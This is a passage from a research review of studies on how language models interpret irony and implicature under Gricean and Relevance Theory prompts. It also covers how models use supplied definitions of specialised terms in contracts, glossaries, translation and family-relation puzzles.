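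Relevance Theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed later, replaces the maxims with a balance of benefit and effort. A remark is more relevant the more it affects what the listener thinks and the less effort it takes to understand. Listeners expect a remark to be worth the effort, and choose their interpretation accordingly.

### The prompts and a worked example

Sato and colleagues compared five kinds of prompt:

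- an instruction to give only the answer;
- an instruction to think step by step first;
- an overview of Grice's theory, with an instruction to reason in line with it;
- an overview of Relevance Theory, with the same instruction;
- the name of either theory, with the same instruction but no explanation.

In one irony question, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The correct reading is that he doesn't want to listen to their arguments, and the literal reading is that he enjoys hearing them fight. The distractors are about the air conditioning and his wife's birthday.

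With the answer-only prompt, a model has to choose immediately, and the literal reading is closest to the father's words. The step-by-step prompt lets it reason first but doesn't tell it what to look for. The overview of Grice's theory suggests that the model should first notice that the remark conflicts with the story, so the father would be breaking the maxim of quality if he meant it literally. It should then assume that he is still trying to communicate something, and use the quarrel to work out what. Under Relevance Theory, the model would reach the same answer by asking which reading makes the remark worth hearing, since a complaint gives the children a reason to stop.

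The overview doesn't mention cars, children or quarrels, so the model must already know that parents dislike such fights. From the overview, it could have learned the procedure, or simply to distrust literal answers.

### How much the theories helped

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Grice overview | Relevance overview | Grice name | Relevance name |
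|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 87.7 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 77.9 | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| phi-4 | 78.1 | 77.5 | 87.7 | 86.7 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.7 | 69.6 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 61.2 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 | 59.2 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 62.3 |

Sato and colleagues measured gains against whichever of the first two prompts did better. The overview of Grice's theory raised scores by between 3.5 points for Llama (3.2 in the paper's text) and 9.6 points for phi-4. The overview of Relevance Theory raised scores for every model except Llama. With either overview, GPT-4o scored above the human average.

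The names alone helped much less. The larger models mostly gained 1 to 3 points, though GPT-4o mini gained 4.2 with the name of Relevance Theory and Qwen2.5-14B gained less than 1 with either name. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with both. Some of these differences are too small to interpret. For example, phi-4's gain of 1.5 points with Grice's name amounts to eight questions, which could all come from the shuffled versions of just two stories.

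Accuracy improved most on irony, rising with Grice's overview from 51 to 70 per cent for Llama and from 74 to 90 for phi-4. On questions about broken maxims, which the overview describes directly, GPT-4o improved from 78 to 89 per cent, but the two smallest models did not improve. Those two also became worse at explaining polite deceit, with Llama falling from 77 to 66 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B from 82 to 72. This may be because Grice's procedure applies to speakers who want the listener to notice the broken maxim, which someone telling a white lie does not want.

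### Does the name bring back the theory?

A theory's name adds almost no information to the prompt, so any gain from it seems to come from the model recalling the theory. Adding Grice's name to the prompt gave GPT-4o 40 per cent of the gain it got from the overview of the theory, but gave phi-4 only 16 per cent.

After reviewers suggested that any learned-sounding name might work as well, Sato and colleagues tested prompts that told the models to reason in line with X-bar theory (an account of sentence structure), computational complexity theory or graph theory. With each of these prompts, every model scored below its better baseline. A generic instruction to make a plan and carry it out gave mixed results and never matched the Grice overview.

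The researchers also invented two theories. "Majoritarian Consensus Pragmatics" holds that a remark means whatever most people take it to mean. "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory" holds that meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speakers stand, so that anything said within 50 centimetres is a command. For each theory, some prompts gave only its name and others included a summary.

| Prompt | GPT-4o (%) | phi-4 (%) |
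|---|---|---|
| Better of the two baselines | 87.7 | 78.1 |
| Grice, name only | 90.2 | 79.6 |
| Majority theory, name only | 87.3 | 81.5 |
| Distance theory, name only | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Grice, overview | 94.0 | 87.7 |
| Majority theory, summary | 86.7 | 80.7 |
| Distance theory, summary | 86.9 | 67.8 |

The gain from Grice's name is weak evidence that the models were recalling his theory. For GPT-4o, the name of the invented distance theory worked as well as Grice's, and for phi-4 both invented names worked slightly better, even though no model can recall a theory that doesn't exist.

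The models may still have been recalling general knowledge of pragmatics, the study of meaning in context, because both invented names contain a form of that word. The word could also simply have prompted them to pay attention to what the speaker intends. Testing an invented name without the word, or a prompt that mentions only "pragmatics", would help to separate these explanations.

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on PRAGMEGA and other questions, in English and Chinese. In one condition, they first had the model consider what the speaker really thought or intended, without mentioning any theory. This raised average accuracy from 73.5 to 76.2 per cent on the English PRAGMEGA questions with labelled wrong answers, a set that includes jokes. The gain is about as large as the typical gain Sato and colleagues found from naming a theory, though they tested different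 models.

### Does the content of the overview matter?

The summaries of the invented theories are a better test of the overviews than the names are. They are similar to Grice's overview in length and layout, so they can largely serve as the matched filler that the study otherwise lacks. All six models scored higher with Grice's overview than with the majority theory's summary, by 4.0 to 7.8 points, which is good evidence that the overview's content mattered. The majority theory is also a demanding comparison, because choosing what most people would understand is a sensible way to take this test. The distance theory is bad advice, and its summary lowered phi-4's score to about 10 points below baseline, though the theory's name alone had raised it slightly.

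Sato and colleagues also report that accuracy correlated only weakly with the length of the prompt (0.18) and of the model's output (0.21). This is much weaker evidence against an effect of length, because the correlation can't separate length from content when the longer prompts were also the ones that explained a theory.

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) suggests that a model can gain from a Gricean procedure without applying the maxims well. The paper describes a program that makes several calls to a language model. It checks a remark against the maxims, picks the violation that seems most plausible, has the model propose four interpretations in its own words, and matches these to the answer options. In tests that included PRAGMEGA's items about broken maxims, the full program multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.1 compared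 with asking a single plain question, and the program without the maxims multiplied them by about 1.75. Replacing the maxims with irrelevant sentences that contained the same keywords, such as whether the answer "is relevant to building a house", gave nearly the same result as leaving them out.

Most of that gain came from proposing interpretations before looking at the options, and Grice's maxims added a little more. The researchers examined the maxim-checking step with GPT-3.5 and found that it marked almost all the maxims as broken, far more than people did. The program mainly helped the two weaker models and did little for GPT-4o. In Sato and colleagues' experiments, step-by-step reasoning alone usually did not help, but an overview of Grice's theory helped a lot. However, their step-by-step prompt never told the model to think of alternative interpretations. The overview may have had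 much the same effect as that instruction, by making the model look for a hidden meaning.

### Better understanding or fewer literal answers

According to the overview of Grice's theory in the prompt, when a remark seems to break a maxim, the speaker must mean "something more or different than the literal meaning". The literal answer is always wrong on these questions, so a model that took this only as a reason to avoid literal answers would score higher without understanding the speakers any better.

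A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. In the English PRAGMEGA questions that Cao and colleagues used, about 79 per cent of the models' errors were literal readings. If the same held for phi-4, which got 22 per cent of the questions wrong with the answer-only prompt, literal readings would account for about 17 of those percentage points. A model that ruled out the literal answer and guessed among the other three would recover nearly 6 of the 17 points, and one with even a partial grasp of the story would recover more. However, a model that avoids the literal answer may still choose another wrong one. When Cao and colleagues prompted models to consider the speaker's mind, non-literal wrong answers made up a larger share of the errors.

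Paired items would settle much of this. The father could make the same remark while his children play quietly, so that the literal reading is correct. If the overview had only made a model avoid literal answers, the model would do worse on that version. Sato and colleagues did not run this test or try overviews that the models had written themselves.

Training experiments offer some indirect evidence that models already have this ability. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PragReST*, had Qwen3 models write their own practice questions and answer them using a script that told them to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said instead. They then fine-tuned each model on its own answers with the script removed, and trained it further with rewards for answers that the original model judged correct. Accuracy on PRAGMEGA rose from 73.4 to 80.5 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter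 model and from 81.7 to 85.8 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter one. The knowledge did not come from a stronger model or human-labelled answers. A generic instruction in place of the script produced more than half of each gain, so comparing alternatives was not essential. But, as with any fine-tuning, the training may have taught part of the skill.

The overviews most likely helped by shifting the models' default reading from the literal meaning towards the speaker's purpose. The models must already have had the social knowledge needed to choose the right answer, but it is less clear that they had an unused ability to judge when a remark is not literal. Even if that judgement did improve, this would not show that the models reason about intentions as Grice thought people do. Gvoždiak (2025) argues in *Pragmatics beyond humans* that Grice's approach depends on assumptions about human speakers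 that fit language models poorly.

### Newer models

Newer models have little room to improve on these questions. In tests by Cao and colleagues with plain prompts, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 97 to 100 per cent on the five English categories, even with its built-in reasoning off or at a minimum. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80 to 93 per cent, so a theory might still help it. They did not try a Gricean prompt. Their prompt about the speaker's mind raised DeepSeek's average English score across all their tasks from 81.2 to 84.9 per cent, but lowered Gemini's from 93.5 to 91.8.

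Many current models reason at length before they answer, which also affects how literally they read. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied how long models reasoned about sentences such as "Some boys play", which usually implies that not all of them do. In 30 of 40 open models, and in GPT-5, more reasoning led to more literal readings of "some", "or" or both. Qwen3-8B often accepted the implied meaning early in its reasoning and then rejected it, but its accuracy on figurative language rose by 10.7 points with more reasoning. Built-in reasoning may therefore make a theory in the prompt less necessary for metaphor but more necessary for words like "some", where the implied meaning follows from Grice's maxim of quantity.

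Models still do worse than people on some harder material. On dialogue from an American sitcom, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 95 per cent on irony, above the 85 per cent average of ten native speakers, but most of the other models fell well below that. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Really Didn't Get That?*, tested eight models on indirect and playful comments from Chinese websites. The models averaged 68.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.8 for people. They often recognised that a comment was ironic or playful but misjudged how the joke worked or what the writer was doing with it. A general reminder to look beyond the literal meaning would not correct these errors.

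## Contract terms with special meanings: when the definition supplies what the model lacks

A definition in a contract can determine an answer by itself, unlike the introspection document and the summaries of Grice's theory, which did not contain the answers to the questions that followed them. Wu and Xiao tested what happens when the definition is missing. Contracts, manuals and online communities often give a familiar word a special meaning and state it in only one place. A model that reads only another part of the text tends to use the word's usual meaning, and its answer may sound right but be wrong.

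According to the answer key for the distribution agreement described earlier, the distributor need not report a confusingly similar name, because "Trademarks" covers only the names in Exhibit A. A reader who took the word in its ordinary sense would probably expect the opposite, since manufacturers usually want to hear about imitations. The reader could guess from the capital letter that the contract defines the word somewhere, but nothing in the reporting clause shows that the meaning is narrow.

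Many systems that answer questions about long documents search for a few relevant passages and show the model only those. When Wu and Xiao tested such searches on contracts, the searches returned the relevant definition in only 29 to 44 per cent of cases.

### The questions and the four conditions

Wu and Xiao used four sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. A model drafted the questions and answer keys. The contracts come from *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), a collection with over 13,000 annotations by legal experts. Those experts did not write or check the questions about special meanings.

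| Set | Where the terms come from | Questions | Keys confirmed by two other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group | 761 | 18 of 20 |
| Contracts | 303 commercial contracts | 6,529, of which 1,500 tested | 13 of 20 |
| Reddit | 35 online communities with their own glossaries | 1,391 | 3 of 20 |
| Exchange | Documentation of a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange | 379 | 5 of 20 |

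Wu and Xiao tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra and two versions of DeepSeek Flash, V4 and V4.1. To check whether the models could follow a definition at all, they used 1,244 human-written items that state a new meaning for a word. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8 per cent of these items, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0 per cent.

Wu and Xiao report results for DeepSeek Flash under four conditions:

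- no definition;
- the source definition, in its original wording;
- a drafted gloss, which is a short explanation that a model wrote from the source;
- a self-written definition, for which DeepSeek Flash knew the general domain but did not see the source.

### The recovered share on real data

The recovered share R of about 0.03, worked out earlier, comes from DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to the synthetic questions. The source definitions raised the model's accuracy by 26.7 points, to 96.6 per cent, while its own definitions raised it by only 0.9 points. With the drafted glosses, accuracy was 94.9 per cent. The source definitions fixed 209 of the 229 original errors and caused 6 new ones, and the drafted glosses fixed 196 and also caused 6. The model's own definitions caused almost as many errors as they fixed. If the questions are treated as independent, a rough 95 per cent range for R is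 −0.09 to 0.16.

The model can't have known the special meanings beforehand, because Wu and Xiao made them up and no training text can have contained them. For these meanings, then, the low share can't mean, as it could elsewhere, that the model knew a concept but defined it badly. The model could also apply a definition, since it scored 96.6 per cent when given the right one. The study lacks matched filler, but the self-written definitions are a rough substitute. They added text about the same term to the prompt and brought almost no net gain, so extra words alone can't explain the 26.7 points.

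Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6-astra made the most errors on redefined common words, fewer on invented words and the fewest on words used in their usual meaning. On the 456 synthetic questions that Wu and Xiao used to compare models, the respective error rates were 44.2, 25.3 and 14.8 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 36.5, 12.7 and 4.2 per cent for GPT-6-astra. Guessing among four options would give 75 per cent errors, so the models evidently inferred a good deal about the invented words from the surrounding text. With redefined common words, they seem to have relied on the usual meaning more than on such clues.

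Part of the large gain on synthetic questions may come from word matching. Because a model drafted the questions, the correct option often shares words with the definition. A simple rule that picks the option with the most shared words found the correct answer on 68.6 per cent of the 456 questions when given the drafted definition, but on only 6.7 per cent when given another term's definition. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions on which this rule failed with all three kinds of definition. On these questions, the source definition still raised accuracy by 29 points, while the self-written one lowered it.

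The next table adds the two sets that Wu and Xiao treat as exploratory. It gives accuracy in per cent, with the numbers of errors fixed and caused in brackets. The recovered shares are calculated from their figures.

| Questions | No definition | Source definition | Drafted gloss | Self-written | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, all 761 | 69.9 | 96.6 (209/6) | 94.9 (196/6) | 70.8 (86/79) | 0.03 |
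| Synthetic, 180 without the shortcut | 61.7 | 91.1 (56/3) | 88.3 (52/4) | 54.4 (15/28) | −0.25 |
| Reddit, 851 on glossary terms | 65.7 | 93.2 (243/9) | 79.0 (171/58) | 61.6 (82/117) | −0.15 |
| Exchange, 250 with a source entry | 67.2 | 94.0 (70/3) | 76.0 (42/20) | 74.0 (40/23) | 0.25 |

A negative share means the model did worse with its own definition than with none. This could happen if writing out the usual meaning makes the model keep to that meaning, when it might otherwise have used clues from the passage.

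The exchange questions have the highest recovered share, perhaps because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had already learned some of the vocabulary. The exchange's software was public in 2025, and Wu and Xiao can't rule out that the models were trained on its documentation. If they were, the measure would be working as intended, with a share near zero for meanings that no model could have learned and a higher share for meanings that may have been in the training data. But the exchange figure comes from a net gain of only 17 questions, and its rough 95 per cent range is 0.02 to 0.49. The writer of the Reddit and exchange questions also saw the source entries, which may have made those entries look more useful than they are.

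On both sets, the gloss that a model drafted from the original wording did much worse than the original wording itself. Paraphrasing a definition for a prompt can remove a detail that the answer depends on.

### Why the definition fixes only half of the errors in real contracts

On the 1,500 contract questions, the original definition raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy only from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent. It fixed 163 of the 320 errors, but it also turned 83 correct answers into errors. That is about 7 per cent of the correct answers, compared with about 1 per cent on the synthetic questions. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which the study's error margins do not cover.

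A contract definition may be incomplete. "The names in Exhibit A" doesn't help a model much if it can't see Exhibit A, and one question in the set depends on an exhibit that is blacked out in the contract. Wu and Xiao had a model classify the 157 remaining errors. It attributed 53 to the usual meaning overriding the definition, 39 to faulty questions, 35 to missing links to other parts of the contract and 15 to inadequate definitions. They consider this breakdown inconclusive because nobody checked whether the labels match the real causes.

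The effect of a definition also depends on the type of question. On a separate set of 671 contract questions about the definitions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77.2 to 98.2 per cent. The 1,500 questions are each about one use of a term elsewhere in the contract, where other clauses may also affect the answer. A small effect on these questions is therefore poor evidence that the definition was unimportant, because it may have been necessary but not sufficient.

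Models can sometimes infer what missing contract text contained. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid one clause of a real contract and asked what it provided, with four options. Across three disputes, six models chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for lay people and nearly 60 for lawyers. Unlike Wu and Xiao's models, these six could read the rest of the contract, which often contained hints. In one agreement, the hidden clause entitled a booking agency to its commission even if the show did not take place, and under a visible clause a cancellation did not affect the commission.

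Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had agreed something unusual. In a contract for bottles, the models often predicted correctly that the buyer had to pay for surplus stock, but they chose the wrong price in all 84 runs that got this far. In 81 of these they picked the ordinary contract price, whereas the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge either the current price or the cost of materials and storage. Stored knowledge can make up for a missing definition when the definition is what one would expect, so supplying the definition matters most for special meanings like that of "Trademarks".

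### Repeated answers and stated confidence give little warning

A tester who doesn't know that a definition is missing may not find out by asking the same question several times, because the model can give the same wrong answer each time. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash each synthetic question ten more times, with some randomness in its choice of answer. On 93 of the 229 questions it had originally got wrong (41 per cent), it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. Taking the majority answer left 62 per cent of the original errors uncorrected, and 65 per cent of those on redefined common words.

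On another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten new answers were correct. The original answer was supposed to be the model's most probable one, so if the model answered directly, ten random draws should almost never all agree on a different one. The two runs may have differed in some way that the paper does not report, which makes the exact rates less certain.

Wu and Xiao also asked the model how confident it was. They measured each warning sign by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across all the synthetic questions they compared, disagreement between repeated answers and low stated confidence both scored about 0.62. On redefined common words, disagreement scored 0.56 and low stated confidence scored 0.46, neither clearly different from chance.

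Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that outputs a confidence score, did slightly better, at 0.64 on both the synthetic questions and a set of contract questions. With a drafted definition in the prompt, these figures rose to 0.82 and 0.87, making the confidence score much more useful. The definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that Jev got better at estimating whether its answers were right.

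Asking a second model helps less than one might hope, because two models that rely on the usual meaning of a word will often make the same mistake. Of the synthetic items that GPT-6-astra got wrong, DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78 per cent wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the expected figure would be 29 per cent.

Repeated errors are common even when no definition is missing. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports them on the American law school entrance test. When the strongest models were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer in all five samples, and majority voting recovered only 18 of 1,037 questions for GPT-5. Reasoning before answering may make agreement even less informative. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found that two wrong answers were more likely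 to coincide with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) traces some agreement to models' preference for options in certain positions, regardless of the question's content.

When a model gives the same confident wrong answer every time, it may be unable to reason about contracts, but it could equally be that the prompt omits a definition, the model isn't using an ability it has, or the answer key is wrong. To find a missing definition, a tester has to check the question against the full document.

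Wu and Xiao's models had to choose an option and could not ask for more information. Allowing them to decline might help, but probably not enough. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), leading models declined to answer only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of questions that lacked a necessary fact. Even after extra training on such questions, one Qwen3 model detected the gap in 77.8 per cent of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6 per cent. The gap may be even harder to detect in a contract clause, because the clause can look complete.

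Models are also unreliable at checking definitions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested models on definitions from an international standard. Most detected falsified definitions well but also rejected many correct ones.

### How far to trust the answer keys

The synthetic results are the most reliable, because Wu and Xiao fixed the meanings in advance and two other models agreed with 18 of the 20 answer keys they checked. For Reddit and the exchange, the two models often classified the source as insufficient to settle the answer. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, most of which the checking models had disagreed on. The reviewer upheld 10 keys, judged 3 borderline, and found 14 questions invalid or unsupported by the source. One question's four options were just the letters A to D. Because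 the questions were deliberately chosen to favour disputed ones, the review doesn't show how common such faults are overall, and most keys remain unchecked.

Even the "Trademarks" key is open to argument. In trademark law, using a confusingly similar name can infringe a registered trademark, so a lawyer might count it as unauthorised use of a name that *is* in Exhibit A. The definition narrows the list of protected names, but it may not determine what counts as using them.

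The questions also target the places where special meanings matter, so they don't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Adding definitions made little difference in two existing contract tests with human-written material. It changed the score for finding relevant clauses by at most 0.3 points and raised accuracy at judging whether a contract supports a given statement by at most 1.1 points.

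### An experiment-planning task where only one model needed the definitions

A model may also reach the same score without a definition by solving the task another way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested models on planning chemistry experiments. Each of 200 simulated reactions follows one of 20 possible mechanisms, the steps by which a catalyst turns a starting material into a product. In each of five rounds, the model chooses the starting concentrations. A program then simulates the experiment, fits all 20 mechanisms to the data so far and gives the model a measure of how well each fits. The run counts as correct if the true mechanism fits best at the end.

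The model never has to name the mechanism, so the definitions can help only by guiding its choice of experiments. For example, one mechanism requires the catalyst to bind a second molecule of the starting material. With this information, a model can propose an experiment with very little starting material, which should slow that mechanism but allow the others to continue.

Kuroki and colleagues then withheld the definitions from two models, leaving only the labels M1 to M20 and the fit scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 13.5 points, from 57.5 to 44.0 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 61.0 to 60.5. Two simple automated strategies that did not use the definitions scored 46.5 and 42.5 per cent. Without the definitions, Gemini 3.1 Pro still outperformed both strategies, but Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed only the weaker one.

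Gemini 3.1 Pro's result does not show that it already knew the definitions. Both models spread their experiments more widely when the definitions were missing, and Kuroki and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro may have found a strategy that worked from the fit scores alone. They caution that the test can't distinguish reasoning based on the definitions from such strategies, that similar scores do not prove the two conditions equivalent, and that both models come from the same company. With 200 reactions, the standard error of each difference is about 5 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so the test could have missed a moderate effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The list of mechanisms comes from a chemistry paper published in 2023, so the models may have recalled it from training.

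Instructions on how to reason did not clearly help in this task. Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to update their list of likely mechanisms, identify how these differed, design an experiment to test the difference and predict its results. Two judge models gave all nine models' predictions higher average scores with these instructions. But the changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 points, and none was clearly different from zero.

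## Whether models use the definitions they are given

In the contract tests, Wu and Xiao either supplied the right definition or left it out. Other researchers have changed the definition to check whether a model follows the one it is given or the word's usual meaning.

### Swapped and slightly wrong definitions

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) had four models sort texts into categories and changed the definitions of those categories. In e-SNLI, the most general of the four datasets, the model decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For example, a sentence about a doctor giving a child a check-up entails that the child is with a doctor, contradicts the claim that the child is alone, and is neutral on whether the child is sick. WellXplain has posts about mental health, sorted by the aspect of well-being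 they concern, HateXplain has posts sorted into hateful, offensive and normal, and WiCE has claims sorted by whether the evidence supports them.

The researchers scored the answers by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For a yes-or-no task,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect score is 1, guessing gives about 0, and −1 means that every answer is wrong. If 90 per cent of posts are harmless, a model that calls everything harmless has an accuracy of 90 per cent but, by convention, an MCC of 0. A more general formula covers three or more labels.

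In the swapping experiment, the researchers paired the labels with the definitions in every possible way, but still marked answers by the labels' true meanings. On e-SNLI, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct pairing and averaged 0.74 over the five wrong ones. On WellXplain, its score fell from 0.35 to 0.17.

Mohammadi and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models generally give priority to the explicit definition, but the size of GPT-4's drop on e-SNLI suggests the opposite. A model that ignored the definitions would have stayed at 0.83. If the labels are equally common and the model's ordinary errors are evenly spread, a model that followed the definitions would have scored about 0 on the three wrong orders that swap two labels and about −0.4 on the two that move all three. Its average would have been about −0.17, and GPT-4's score fell only a tenth of the way there from 0.83. On WellXplain,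 GPT-4's score fell about half the way to what following the definitions would produce. But a model that was guessing would also score close to 0 there, so GPT-4 may have been guessing rather than following the swapped definitions.

The e-SNLI definitions were circular. They defined "entailment" as the premise entailing the hypothesis and "contradiction" as the hypothesis contradicting the premise, so they wouldn't help a reader who didn't already know the words. Adding them lowered the scores of all four models, including GPT-4's from 0.86 to 0.80 and Mistral-7B's from 0.57 to 0.32. The WellXplain definitions were informative, and adding them raised GPT-4's score from 0.41 to 0.46.

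In another experiment, the researchers wrote definitions that were slightly or completely wrong. A slightly wrong one defined "entailment" to mean that the hypothesis is possibly true, rather than necessarily true. On e-SNLI, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both the correct and the slightly wrong definitions, and declined to answer with the completely wrong ones. On HateXplain, it scored 0.44 with correct definitions, 0.36 with slightly wrong ones and 0.31 with completely wrong ones. Differences of this size should be treated with caution because scores varied between experiments. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 0.51, 0.40 and 0.32 on e-SNLI with correct definitions across the paper's three experiments.

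### Newer models and false definitions

Those four models date from 2023 and 2024. More recent tests suggest that many models now follow a supplied meaning readily, sometimes too readily. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) gave new meanings to 150 familiar Mandarin nouns and had nine models translate short sentences into English. One prompt stated that the word for "programmer" means "apple". Overall, the models used the supplied meaning in 75 per cent of translations and the usual one in 19 per cent. They used the supplied meaning more often when it suited the sentence (86 per cent) than when the usual one did (64 per cent), and somewhat more often for rare words than for common ones.

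The wording around the definition strongly affected how often models used it. They used the supplied meaning in 82 per cent of translations when given a bare dictionary entry, and in 72 per cent when the same entry was presented as a rule in a language game. Even when the prompt told them to ignore newly created word meanings, they used them 60 per cent of the time. Writing "may mean" instead of "means" lowered the overall share from 75 to 57 per cent. Repeating the definition up to five times in the same place did not raise the share, but putting a second copy after the sentence did.

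DeepSeek-LLM-7B, an older and smaller model, used the supplied meaning in 25 per cent of translations, while Gemma-3-27B used it in 98 per cent. In each of the four open model families, the larger model used it more often. GPT-5.5 followed instructions most closely. With reasoning switched on, it never used the supplied meaning when the prompt said to ignore it, and used it more than 99 per cent of the time under the other instructions. Reasoning instead made the two Qwen3 models use the supplied meaning almost always, whatever the instruction.

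These results are another reason why a drop in score under a false definition is hard to interpret. A model that can use a word correctly without being given its definition can still follow a glossary that redefines it.

A definition is easy to use when it only replaces one word with another. If "programmer" now means "apple", the model can use what it has already learned about apples. Even then, the old meaning may not disappear. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tests this by giving models a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", then asking for a word related to "doctor". For comparison, the glossary gives a neutral word the same meaning. Wu and colleagues, who summarise the results, report that the familiar associations still affected the probabilities the model assigned to the old and new answers.

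### The same family relations in ordinary and invented words

A correct, complete and clear definition can still help a model less than a familiar word. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) tested four models on 500 family puzzles, each in two versions. In one puzzle, the ordinary version states that Julia and Ben are siblings, that Ben is a parent of Eric, and whether each person is male or female. It then asks how Julia is related to Eric. The other version first explains that nuk(x,y) means "x is a parent of y" and wug(x,y) means "x and y are siblings", then gives the facts as wug(Julia,Ben) and nuk(Ben,Eric). The answer to both versions is "aunt".

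The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 5.4 |

None of these gaps is likely to be chance. Gemma 4 26B, for instance, solved 135 puzzles only in ordinary words and 2 only in invented ones. Part of Qwen3.8-27B's gap comes from answers outside the accepted list, such as "grandchild" where the key required a word that gives the sex. But even among its answers on the list, 82 per cent were correct with ordinary words and 57 per cent with invented ones. Qwen3.8-Max had trouble mainly with great-aunts and great-uncles. Without those puzzles, its gap shrinks to 1.4 points, which could be chance.

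In one of the failures, Adam is married to Kevin, and Iris is Kevin's parent, so Adam is Iris's son-in-law. All four models got this right when the problem used ordinary words, but when it used invented words, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, and the fourth answered "brother-in-law".

The models can't have lacked the concepts, since they used the same ones in the ordinary version and the definitions were in plain English. With the invented words, they also had to translate "wug" into "sibling" and keep track of who stands in which position before answering. When Pashby allowed up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B scored about 84 per cent on both versions and the two Gemma models scored at least 98.6 per cent on both. Very short reasoning allowances did not help, and at 32 tokens all four models did worse on the invented words than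 with reasoning off.

Showing the models a list of the 15 permitted answers also narrowed the gap. On a second set of puzzles, which added irrelevant relatives, Gemma 4 31B's gap fell from 35.6 to 4.0 points, and Qwen3.8-27B did better with the invented words. Pashby points out that the experiment can't show whether the list helped the models translate or only helped them find the right word for the answer. The invented-word prompts were also longer and sometimes gave the facts in a different order, so the gap reflects the whole presentation, not just the vocabulary.

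A model has already learned how to use a familiar name, but it has to work out how to use an invented one from the definition in the prompt. In tests of definition effects, if a definition works under its usual name but not under the invented name used as a control, the model may simply have had no chance to work this out.

### When a name is enough

A familiar name has this advantage only if the model has learned what the name stands for. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied how much wording a concept needs, using 1,270 criteria for judging texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and 14 models of different sizes from five families. One model labels texts according to a criterion, and a second sees only the labelled texts and writes an instruction to reproduce those labels. The first model then labels new texts using that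 instruction, and the researchers measure how closely these labels agree with the ones it gives under the original prompt. High agreement means that the second model's instruction conveyed the concept.

The prompts could contain the concept's name, a definition, an explanation of how the concept works, or a full packet with all of these and some examples. None of these worked in the smallest models, with up to 3 billion parameters, which performed at chance even on mechanical rules such as checking for a question mark. The explanation worked best for 47 per cent of concepts at 7 billion parameters, while the full packet worked best for 66 per cent at 70 billion.

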